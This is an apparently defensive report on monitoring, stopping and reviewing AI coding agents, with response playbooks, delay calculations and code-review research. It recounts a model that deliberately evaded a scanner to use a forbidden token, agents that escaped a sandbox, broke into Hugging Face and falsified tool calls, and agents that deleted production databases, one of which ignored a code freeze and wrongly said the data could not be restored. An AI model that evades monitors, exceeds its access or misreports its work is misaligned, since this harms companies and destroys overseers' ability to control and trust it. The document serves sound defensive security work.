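By July 2026, OpenAI had a monitor that could intervene during a session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and kept trying when blocked. In one session, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token it wasn't supposed to use. The model then took a series of steps to get around the scanner and stated this purpose in its comments. OpenAI says that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the overall result would not be.

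An automatic reviewer that evaluates one request at a time can miss such a sequence. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that tracks the entire session as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

This design leaves the decision to resume a paused session to the developer, who knows the task but also wants it finished. A developer who approves permission prompts by habit may resume sessions the same way. A company that adopts the design should also report each pause to the SOC, at least when the developer resumes within a few seconds.

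To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, without giving a rate, and that everything they missed was low severity. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so the comparison is only approximate. Many SOCs would also rate two of the missed cases higher than low severity. In one, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to reach colleagues' machines. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and only a time-out prevented this.

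OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after restoring access.

### A response playbook

Once an analyst or a monitor decides that an agent is doing harm, the SOC has five main steps available.

| Step | Can it run automatically? | Cost if the alert was false |
|---|---|---|
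| Preserve evidence | Yes, for every serious alert | Storage, and more people with access to prompts |
| Pause or end the session | A pause, yes; ending it needs more certainty | Minutes of work, or a half-finished database change |
| Revoke tokens | Yes, for the agent's own short-lived tokens | Other programs fail if they share the key |
| Block an MCP server | Yes, if few people use it | Everyone who uses the server loses its tools |
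| Isolate the machine | Only on strong evidence | The developer can't work until somebody lifts the isolation |

Preserving evidence comes first because the other steps can destroy it. A cloud container may disappear when its session ends. If the SOC isolates a laptop, unsent telemetry can't reach the collector, so the analyst has to retrieve the local transcript through the EDR software.

Ending the session stops the agent from requesting more actions, but programs it has already started may keep running, so the SOC also needs to stop them. Interrupting a program can itself do harm. For example, a database migration that stops halfway may leave the data in a worse state than one that finishes.

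Revoking a token works only if the agent can't get another one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a later test found signing keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to an internal server. The company had already revoked agents' credentials two weeks before. Responders therefore have to replace both the tokens and the keys that create them.

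An MCP server may be a local program, which EDR can stop, or a remote service, which the company can block at the network. Most of the servers at Elastic had only one or two users, so blocking one of those by mistake would inconvenience very few people, but blocking the company's ticket system would affect many more.

Stojkovski, in *Enterprise Claude governance with your SIEM and BlinkOps*, sets out how a SOAR product could choose among such steps. BlinkOps sells the product. A fixed script first collects the user's role, the state of the laptop, the reputation of any web address and the user's earlier alerts. A model then assigns a severity, and another script carries out the response for that level:

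- Low: post a message in the security channel.
- Medium: end the developer's session or push a stricter policy, then notify the developer and their manager.
- High: isolate the laptop, disable the user's access and revoke all API keys.
- Critical: lock the account completely.

The fixed script avoids the problem of an agent that searches badly, but its own lookups can also fail. If Claude Code's telemetry doesn't include the laptop's name, the script may be unable to find the right EDR record. It should then report that the lookup failed, because if it reports zero EDR alerts, the model can't tell a failed lookup from a clean laptop.

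The model in this design can't run commands, but its severity rating still triggers them. Hostile text could hide an attack by lowering the rating or lock a developer out by raising it. For the top two levels, a company could require confirmation from a person or a second signal that doesn't come from text an attacker can write.

### What a wrong stop costs

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping someone wrongly. An automatic stop is worthwhile when:

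p × H > (1 − p) × C

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the earlier calculation for Elastic's volume gave 22 false alerts a day and a p of about 3.6%. If each false alert isolated a laptop for an hour, developers would lose 22 hours a day, and the policy would save time overall only if stopping a real incident saved more than about 27 hours of work. With a ten-minute pause instead, developers would lose less than four hours a day, and stopping a real incident would have to save more than about four and a half hours.

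The formula leaves out how developers react. A team that loses access to its laptops every week because of false alarms will ask for exemptions, and those exemptions will also apply during a real attack. Pausing the agent first and isolating the laptop only after a second signal keeps most of the benefit with much less disruption. H also shrinks with every minute of delay, since a stop can't prevent harm that has already happened.

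People can also be too reluctant to stop an agent. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool correctly alerted OpenAI to suspicious network scanning, but responders traced it to a security evaluation and wrongly advised that the run didn't need to stop. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reads OpenAI's account as showing that the company missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour.

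OpenAI has since made pausing the default when responders are unsure. It aims for its research monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. This default suits research runs because OpenAI can usually repeat them. For an agent in the middle of a production deployment, a company would need to decide beforehand how to pause it safely.

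### How quickly a new policy reaches a running agent

A running session may not pick up a stricter policy promptly, so pushing one is not a reliable way to stop an agent quickly. Cursor and Codex need a restart before some changes take effect, while Claude Code can apply some during a session and records when it does.

A company can measure the delay for Claude Code by making a harmless change to its managed settings and comparing the time of the change with the time of the resulting event from each open session. The longest delay matters more than the average, because the problem might be on the slowest laptop.

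A hook can stop a harmful session faster than a policy change. If the company has already installed a blocking hook that checks the company's server before each tool call, an analyst can mark the session as stopped on that server, and the hook refuses the agent's next tool call. The developer keeps their laptop and account. Stojkovski says that Claude Code's hooks can block a command even in the mode that skips permission checks. However, a hook can't interrupt a command that is already running, and if it fails open, the agent carries on whenever the server is unreachable.

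## When agents act faster than the response

Every way of stopping an agent takes time, and the agent keeps working until the stop takes effect. The response delay is the time from an agent's action until someone or something prevents further harm. A company that knows its response delay and roughly how fast its agents work can estimate how many actions they will complete before they are stopped.

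### How many actions fit into the delay

The delay has six parts. The laptop has to send the record (export), and the SIEM has to receive and index it (ingestion). The record then waits for the detection rule's next run. If the rule raises an alert, the alert waits in a queue until an analyst investigates it and contains the agent. If r is the agent's rate of action, then:

actions before the stop = r × (export + ingestion + rule wait + queue + investigation + containment)

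Suppose an agent makes six tool calls a minute, and the first harmful call sets off an alert during working hours.

| Part of the delay | Time | Basis | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 10 seconds | Assumption | 1 |
| Ingestion | 30 seconds | Assumption | 3 |
| Rule wait | 2.5 minutes | Average for a rule that runs every five minutes | 15 |
| Analyst queue | 20 minutes | Assumption | 120 |
| Investigation | 30 minutes | Elastic's estimate for triage by hand | 180 |
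| Containment | 5 minutes | Assumption | 30 |
| Total | 58 minutes | | 349 |

Of the 349 actions, 300 happen while the alert is waiting in the queue or being investigated. Running the rule every minute instead of every five minutes would prevent only 12. A company that wants a shorter delay should therefore speed up the human response before working on the data pipeline.

| Response | Delay | Actions |
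|---|---|---|
| By hand, in working hours | 58 minutes | 349 |
| Triage agent takes 3 minutes, but the alert still waits 20 | 31 minutes | 187 |
| Triage agent starts at once, and a person contains the agent | 11 minutes | 67 |
| Triage agent starts at once, and software pauses the agent within 10 seconds | 6 minutes | 38 |
| By hand, after the alert waits 14 hours overnight | 14.6 hours | 5,269 |

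In the fastest case, waiting for the rule to run makes up about 40% of the delay, so running it more often becomes worthwhile once the company has automated the rest. The overnight case matters mostly for unattended agents, since few developers leave an agent working on a laptop for 14 hours.

A company can replace the assumed rate with one measured from its own agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's traces record the time spent waiting for a permission decision separately from execution time, so the company can see how fast an agent works when nobody has to approve its actions. Because a single call can run a script that deletes a thousand files, the rate of calls doesn't show how much an agent can change in a given time.

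The calculation also assumes that a rule catches the first harmful action. If the company instead relies on a review after each session, like the one OpenAI runs on its internal coding agents, an agent working at this rate will finish all 1,800 actions of a five-hour session before the review begins.

### A production database deleted in one call

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The fastest response in the table takes six minutes.

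The published accounts largely repeat Crane's. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays his statement that the same call wiped the backups stored with the database, and reports a 30-hour outage. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and used a token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed such a deletion.

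The accounts differ on how much PocketOS lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, reports significant data loss and the deletion of all backups, but an AI system wrote its summary. Crane's own claim covers only "volume-level backups", and The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

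The evidence for the agent's reasons is weaker than the evidence for the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated. The Verge advises readers to treat such details with caution because they come partly from the chatbot. A model generates its explanation after the event, so the explanation may not describe what led to the call. A log of the call, the token and the developer's request would be better evidence.

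An earlier case turned out better. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database, despite his instruction to make no changes during a code freeze. The agent responded that he couldn't restore the data, but the restore worked when he tried it. In both cases, the user noticed and publicised the loss, and the user's account is the main evidence.

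### The alerts before and after the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 took days, so there was time to respond. It happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. An ordinary company deployment would be different, but the incident is still useful here because OpenAI has published the times of its alerts and what its staff did about them.

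| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Alert or evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The people in charge of incident response still didn't grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported network scanning | On-call staff investigated and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal package server went down | Responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
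| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack | Hugging Face cut off network access on 13 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials in OpenAI's evidence matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

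The on-call staff misjudged the June alert even though they had found that the agents were using a message board. Exporting logs faster or running the rules more often would not have changed that decision.

The response on 5 July was quicker, but its effect didn't last. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

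All three of OpenAI's alerts fell on a weekend. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the 19 July alert, nearly six times the 58 minutes in the worked example. That alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in California, which may explain part of the delay.

By 14:43, while the response was delayed, agents had stolen access tokens and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Just before 16:00 they gained full control of the machine that ran the package server, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. They solved their assigned challenge three minutes before responders began to stop the runs. If responders had stopped the runs within the hour that OpenAI's new targets allow, they would probably have prevented all of this.

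Containment also continued long after the first stop. OpenAI deleted the new administrator account eight hours after the agent created it, and responders removed 22 such accounts in the first hours of 20 July. They found and shut down a remaining version from the same family of models on 29 July. The five minutes for containment in the worked example cover only the first effective stop, and the clean-up will probably take much longer.

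OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and someone would still have had to act on the page to prevent the breach.

### The delay at Hugging Face

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the consultancy noze's summary of the company's own report. That total includes early actions outside Hugging Face's systems. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds.

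Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts security signals. According to noze's summary of the later report, several tools, including the SIEM, produced signals, but the company failed to raise their severity, so nobody connected them during the attack.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If so, Hugging Face detected it on 11 July, and based on the daily totals, between about 5,000 and 12,700 of the recorded actions came afterwards. If Hugging Face had ended the attack within an hour of detecting it, about 320 actions would have come afterwards at the busiest day's rate.

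OpenAI says its agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's production system to administrator access across several server clusters in under 13 hours, so an overnight delay would have been too long. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This addresses the time alerts wait in the queue, which is the part of the delay that grows most at weekends.

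Another laboratory case, also not an ordinary company deployment, shows how long the delay can be when nobody notices an action. An agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but this came to light only in August, more than six weeks later. The press reported it on 10 September.

### How much people can read

Investigations take longer when many agents are involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the Hugging Face attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

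If a person needs 30 seconds to read and understand one message or file, 70,000 of them would take 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days. At ten seconds each, they would take 24 eight-hour days. The agents produced them in a little over five days, so at 30 seconds each, about five people would have had to read around the clock to keep up with the average rate, and more at the peak on 11 July.

Besides the messages, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which they describe as extremely long. Even at one hour each, reading the transcripts would take another 163 working days. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. AI agents did much of the analysis, but the investigators warn that these agents were often unreliable.

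Hugging Face also used AI for its investigation, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. The hosted models it tried first refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own servers. Companies should choose and test a model before an incident so that they don't lose time to refusals while the agent keeps working.

A fast investigation can also be incomplete. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Replacing only those would have left the attacker with working credentials.

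Reading only a few sessions closely would have saved time, but investigators could have missed how the agents worked together. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Someone reading one transcript at a time might see an agent doing a strange task without learning that hundreds of others were working on the same plan.

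The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of them. The falsified calls the investigators saw were small tests, but their automated search missed some cases. Independent records, such as EDR and network logs, therefore matter more when agents may have a reason to mislead whoever checks their work.

Ordinary developers face a smaller version of the problem when they run several agents at once. If each agent acts every ten seconds and the developer needs five seconds to read an action, following two agents takes all of the developer's time, and with four agents the developer can read only half the actions.

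The developer could instead read a random sample. Someone who reads one action in ten has an 88% chance of seeing at least one instance of a mistake that an agent makes 20 times, but only a 10% chance of seeing a deletion that happens once. Sampling is a reasonable way to find repeated mistakes, but a company shouldn't rely on it to protect a production database.

### Preventing harm or undoing it

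PocketOS is the strongest case for the view that agents act so fast that only controls applied before execution are effective. The deletion was complete before anyone could have read an alert about it. Uploads of customer data are also hard to undo, because a company can't retrieve copies that a stranger already has.

Most of what coding agents do can be undone. If an agent makes 349 bad edits on a separate branch of the code, the developer can discard the branch. A late response then wastes some work, whereas requiring approval for every edit would bring back approval fatigue. But the company needs a record of which changes the agent made, or the developer may have to discard good work too.

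| Action | Can the company undo it an hour later? | What the company should rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code on a branch | Yes, from version control | Later detection |
| Reset a test database | Yes, by rebuilding it | Later detection |
| Delete a production database | Only from a backup that the agent can't delete | A block beforehand, with the backup in reserve |
| Write wrong values into production records | Only from a backup made before the first wrong value | Detection before that backup expires |
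| Send a password to an outsider | No, but the company can replace the password | A block beforehand, and a password with few permissions |
| Send customer data to an outsider | No | A block beforehand |

Preventive controls can fail, as the isolation around OpenAI's agents did. Hugging Face's detection came late but still ended the attack. OpenAI concludes that companies need several independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. The incident is weaker evidence of how well ordinary approval checks work, because the agents ran without them. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

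Backups make late detection tolerable only if the agent's credentials can't delete them and the company notices the problem while a good copy still exists. At PocketOS, the agent's credentials could delete the backups the company lost. Suppose a company backs up a database every hour and keeps each copy for seven days. If an agent deletes the database, the company loses at most an hour of new records. But if an agent has been writing wrong prices for ten days, every remaining copy contains wrong prices.

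Restoring a backup takes time as well. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had a 30-hour outage. A company can measure how long a restore takes in advance by restoring a copy to a test system. The test also shows whether the backup works, and the Replit case suggests that testing is safer than asking the agent.

Narrow credentials, which people also cite when arguing that late detection is tolerable, provide much of their benefit before execution. If PocketOS's token hadn't allowed deletions, Railway would have refused the call, however quickly the agent made it. Narrow credentials also limit later damage, because an agent or a thief can do less with them while the company investigates.

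A company can also delay a few dangerous actions without slowing the agent's other work. For example, an infrastructure provider could hide a deleted database immediately but keep its contents for seven days. Even after the 14.6-hour overnight delay, the company would have more than six days to cancel the deletion. The agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten or skip the waiting period.

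## Reviewing code that arrives faster than people can read it

An agent can put a vulnerability into production without running any command that a guardrail should stop. Suppose the tests for auth.ts fail because they use expired login tokens. The agent could put fresh tokens in the tests, or it could change auth.ts to accept expired ones. If it changes auth.ts, it reads two files, edits one and runs "npm test", and the tests pass. All of this stays inside the sandbox, an automatic reviewer has little reason to refuse it, and the SOC gets no alert. The harm begins after the company deploys the change and somebody logs in with an old token, perhaps months later.

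Code review is a separate checkpoint because the reviewer judges the finished change. On most teams, the author submits a pull request and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the main branch. The colleague can stop the change with one comment if they notice that the expiry check is gone, but they need time to read the code.

### A queue with too few reviewers

Suppose a team's reviewers spend 25 hours a day on review between them and need 30 minutes for each change, so they can clear 50 changes a day. If changes arrive at random and review times vary at random, the simplest queue formula gives the average time from submission to finished review, in working days:

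W = 1 ÷ (c − a)

Here c is the number of changes the team can clear in a day and a is the number that arrive. The formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer, so real times would be somewhat longer.

| Changes arriving a day | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|
| 40 | 48 minutes |
| 45 | 1.6 hours |
| 49 | 8 hours, a full working day |
| 80 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 30 a day |

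If agents double the team's output from 40 changes a day to 80, the backlog reaches 600 after 20 working days, and a change submitted then waits another 12 working days. Few companies would accept that delay. Reviewers could instead spend less time on each change, which at 80 a day means under 19 minutes. Or the company could relax its rules and let some changes merge unread. If reviews still took 30 minutes each, at least 30 of the 80 changes would merge without human review, so people would review at most 62.5% of them.

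### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, using AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers can't say exactly how much of the rise it caused. Their main estimate is that AI increased the number of pull requests by a factor of about 1.5.

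The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

All three outcomes of the queue calculation occurred at this company. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that got a written human review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Reviewers also wrote comments on a smaller share of changes, while approvals without a comment held steady at about half. An approval without a comment leaves no evidence that anyone read the code, though someone may have. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes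 through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the overall wait by keeping those changes out of the human queue.

### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly over the period, and the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because review had become more lenient. The revert rate is more informative because it should have risen if agents had been breaking things in ways that people notice within days.

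He and colleagues also looked for repairs other than reverts. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these authors seem to have been busier in general.

Neither measure would detect the expired tokens. Login works, so nobody has a reason to revert the change. If someone finds the flaw a year later, developers will probably write a fix rather than revert the change, because other code will depend on it by then.

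The number of serious vulnerabilities can also rise while the rate per change stays flat. If one change in 1,000 contains a serious vulnerability, a company that merges 3,000 changes a month ships three vulnerabilities. At 3.1 times the volume, it ships about nine. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

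### Where the extra code goes

Much of the extra code never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that autocomplete and coding agents together led developers to make 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but to work on only 50% more projects and publish only 30% more releases.

The researchers attribute the shrinkage to stages that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. A one-stage version of their model gives a sense of the size. If code and human effort count equally, and human effort stays the same while the amount of code rises by a factor of x, output rises by a factor of:

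(0.5 × x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times the code, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code it rises by 26%.

This bottleneck has a benefit for security teams, because a flaw in code that never ships can't hurt a customer. A company that relaxes review to release faster loses some of that protection. But the study doesn't establish how much of the bottleneck comes from review. Some of the new code may be experiments that nobody meant to release, and the researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

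### Vulnerabilities in agent-written code

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no discussion and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A pull request that fixes one flaw and adds another counts as no net change. The remainder, about 15 in every 1,000, includes improvements as well as new flaws.

The flaws that do appear are mostly familiar. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, picked out 675 security-related submissions from more than 33,000 by agents. The recurring weaknesses included injection flaws, in which a program runs a user's input as a command, and path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder.

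Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The researchers deleted a piece of code that had once contained a memory flaw and asked an agent to write it again. In one version of the project, similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check, and in the other it didn't. The share of solutions that compiled and withstood the known attack was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the version without the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were also affected.

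The researchers chose places where a flaw had already occurred and similar code existed nearby, so an ordinary task would probably show a smaller effect. In a second test, agents wrote web applications next to existing, unrelated ones that they didn't need to consult. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results fell by only 3.4 percentage points.

A general reminder to follow good security practice helped but didn't solve the problem. With the reminder, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions withstood the attack in the secure version of the C and C++ projects, but only 68% did in the insecure version. When the researchers asked three of the models to check their own vulnerable code, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without that request, the five models rarely mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it most often, in 11.8%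 of cases, and three models never mentioned it.

Asking the agent to review its work before submitting it is therefore worth the small effort. It also makes sense to fix known flaws in a part of the code before assigning agents to extend it. Sun and colleagues worry that each copied flaw will become an example for the next one, which is plausible, but they tested only a single step of that process.

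### Rules for merging

Branch protection is a setting on the code host that blocks merging into the main branch until the code meets conditions such as passing tests and getting approval from someone other than the author. It applies to code from any agent, including one the company doesn't know about, because the host enforces it.

Agents create a few loopholes in two-person review. If an agent submits a change under its own account, the developer who gave it the task may count as the second person and approve the change alone. The company should require approval from somebody else. An approval should also lapse when the agent adds new commits, and the agent's credentials shouldn't let it change the protection rules.

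A code owners file lists the people who must approve changes to particular files. The company could list its identity team as the owner of auth.ts and its operations team as the owner of the deployment settings, so that the people who know the code best see every change to it.

This works less well when a flaw depends on several files. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A pull request changed the kind of table number that one part of the program expected, but another part still passed the old kind. The code that made the change dangerous wasn't in the pull request, so its owner might never have been asked to review the change.

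Reviewers can make better use of the same hours by spending more time on riskier changes. In the queue example, suppose 20 of the 80 daily changes touch sensitive code. Reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each of those and ten minutes on each of the other 60, for a total of 25 hours. Someone would still read every change, and the sensitive ones would get more time than they did before agents were introduced. This approach depends on sorting the changes correctly, because reviewers have only ten minutes to find a flaw in a change marked as low risk.

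A company can run automated tests and scanners on every change without waiting for a reviewer. A scanner can find known patterns, such as a stored password or a dependency with a published flaw, but it probably won't detect that a login token lasts longer than the company intends. A test that checks whether the system rejects expired tokens would catch the problem, provided the agent can't delete the test. The identity team should therefore own the test file as well.

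### Model reviewers

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) argues that rule-based tools alone can't cover the growing volume of code. A model reviewer can read every change and explain any suspected problems. Yang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues studied bugs in general. Most of that team worked at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells the Copilot software they used. The vendor figures below come from OpenAI's announcement of its security reviewer, Codex Security.

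| Reviewer | Test | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models in general coding agents | 265 changes that introduced vulnerabilities | Found 32.5% to 78.1% | University of Illinois |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Security | Same changes | Found 47.5%, against 55.8% without it | University of Illinois |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's security harness | Same changes, except five it didn't complete | Found 7.7 percentage points more than without it | University of Illinois |
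| Claude Opus 5 in Copilot's command-line agent | 1,000 open-source changes with known bugs | Found 71.9% in its first five comments | Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft |
| Codex Security | 1.2 million customer commits | Reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings | OpenAI |

OpenAI's figures count reports, so they don't show how many flaws the product missed. The Illinois results suggest that Codex Security reports less partly because it misses flaws, since it reported nothing on most of the tasks that only the plain agent solved. Anthropic's harness found more flaws but cost about ten times as much and produced more findings to read.

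None of these sources gives a false-alarm rate, and the Illinois team says it didn't measure one. OpenAI says false positives fell by more than 50% during testing, but that could mean a fall from 80% to 39% or from 10% to 4%. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found many false positives and very low accuracy in three small open models, which is weak evidence about the larger ones.

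Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change in the Microsoft test. At 80 changes a day, that would be roughly 500 comments, which would take up a third of the team's 25 hours at a minute each. A company could have developers mark each comment as right or wrong for a few weeks to calculate its own false-alarm rate before letting a model block merges.

A comment on the right file may still describe the wrong problem, as happened in 68% of the misses in the Illinois test. In one change to curl, a widely used download program, the code kept pointing to memory that the program had already released. All eight models commented on the file, but four said the memory was never released and the three GPT models reported a logic error. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) treats flagging a change and identifying its flaw as separate things to measure. A developer may fix the problem described in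 the comment and assume the code is now safe.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection. It concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write, so it recommends requiring several different models to approve a change before it merges. The Illinois data suggest that this helps less than one might hope, because models often miss the same vulnerabilities. The four best models each missed between 22% and 26% of the vulnerabilities. If their misses were independent, all four would have missed the same vulnerability in about one of the 265 changes, but they did so in 24.

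People and models together do better than either alone. In the Microsoft test, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those people had missed. The researchers put the combined rate at 82.1%, but this depends on their choice to make half of the bugs ones people had caught, which fixed the human rate at 50%.

The models did up to 25.5% worse on two private company repositories, partly because finding more of the bugs there required knowledge from outside the change. They also missed more bugs in larger changes, which is a problem because the median pull request at the company He and colleagues studied grew from 35 lines to 61. On this evidence, a company should run a model reviewer on every change it can afford to, but the model's approval shouldn't satisfy a rule that requires human approval.

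### From a commit to the session behind it

Suppose somebody discovers the expired-token flaw eight months after the change merged. Version control shows which commit last altered the line, when, and under whose account. That account may be the developer's even if an agent wrote the line. An investigator can try to get from the commit to the agent's session:

1. Find the pull request that contained the commit, and read the approvals and comments.
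2. Follow the link to the session if the commit has one, as Copilot's do, or search the agent's telemetry for the commit's identifier.
3. Use the session's identifier to retrieve the developer's request, the files the agent read and the tests it ran.

The second step often fails if the team combines a pull request's commits into one when merging, because the code host creates a new commit whose identifier never appeared in the agent's telemetry. The investigator then has to look up the original commits in the pull request. A company can avoid this by writing the session's identifier into the commit message and keeping that line when it merges.

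If the developer commits the agent's edits by hand, the telemetry may contain the edits but no commit. For unattended jobs, the program that starts Claude Code can pass in a trace identifier, which Claude Code adds to its event records. An investigator can then use the identifier to find the agent's actions in a given build job.

A "made with AI" label is useful but incomplete. The company in the study by He and colleagues labelled pull requests made with AI and kept usage logs for its two main tools. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of either tool, 36 had submitted at least one labelled change. Some may have used a tool without usage logs. An investigator relying on the logs alone would have found no session for those changes.

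The investigator can use the session to find out whether the developer asked for expired tokens to be accepted or the agent chose that itself. The list of files the agent read may be even more useful. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their vulnerable code, in 76.5% of cases the explanation was that the agent had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. If the agent read another login file before editing auth.ts, that file may contain the original flaw, and agents that read it in other sessions may have copied the flaw too. The company can check the changes from those sessions first instead of searching the whole codebase.

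All of this requires the session's records to exist eight months later, and many expire well before then. A company that doesn't want to store prompts for that long can delete them on the normal schedule but keep a short record for as long as the code is in use. The record would list the commit, the session, the model version, the files the agent read and the person who approved the change. The investigator might not be able to tell why the agent accepted expired tokens, but could still find other places where it might have done the same.
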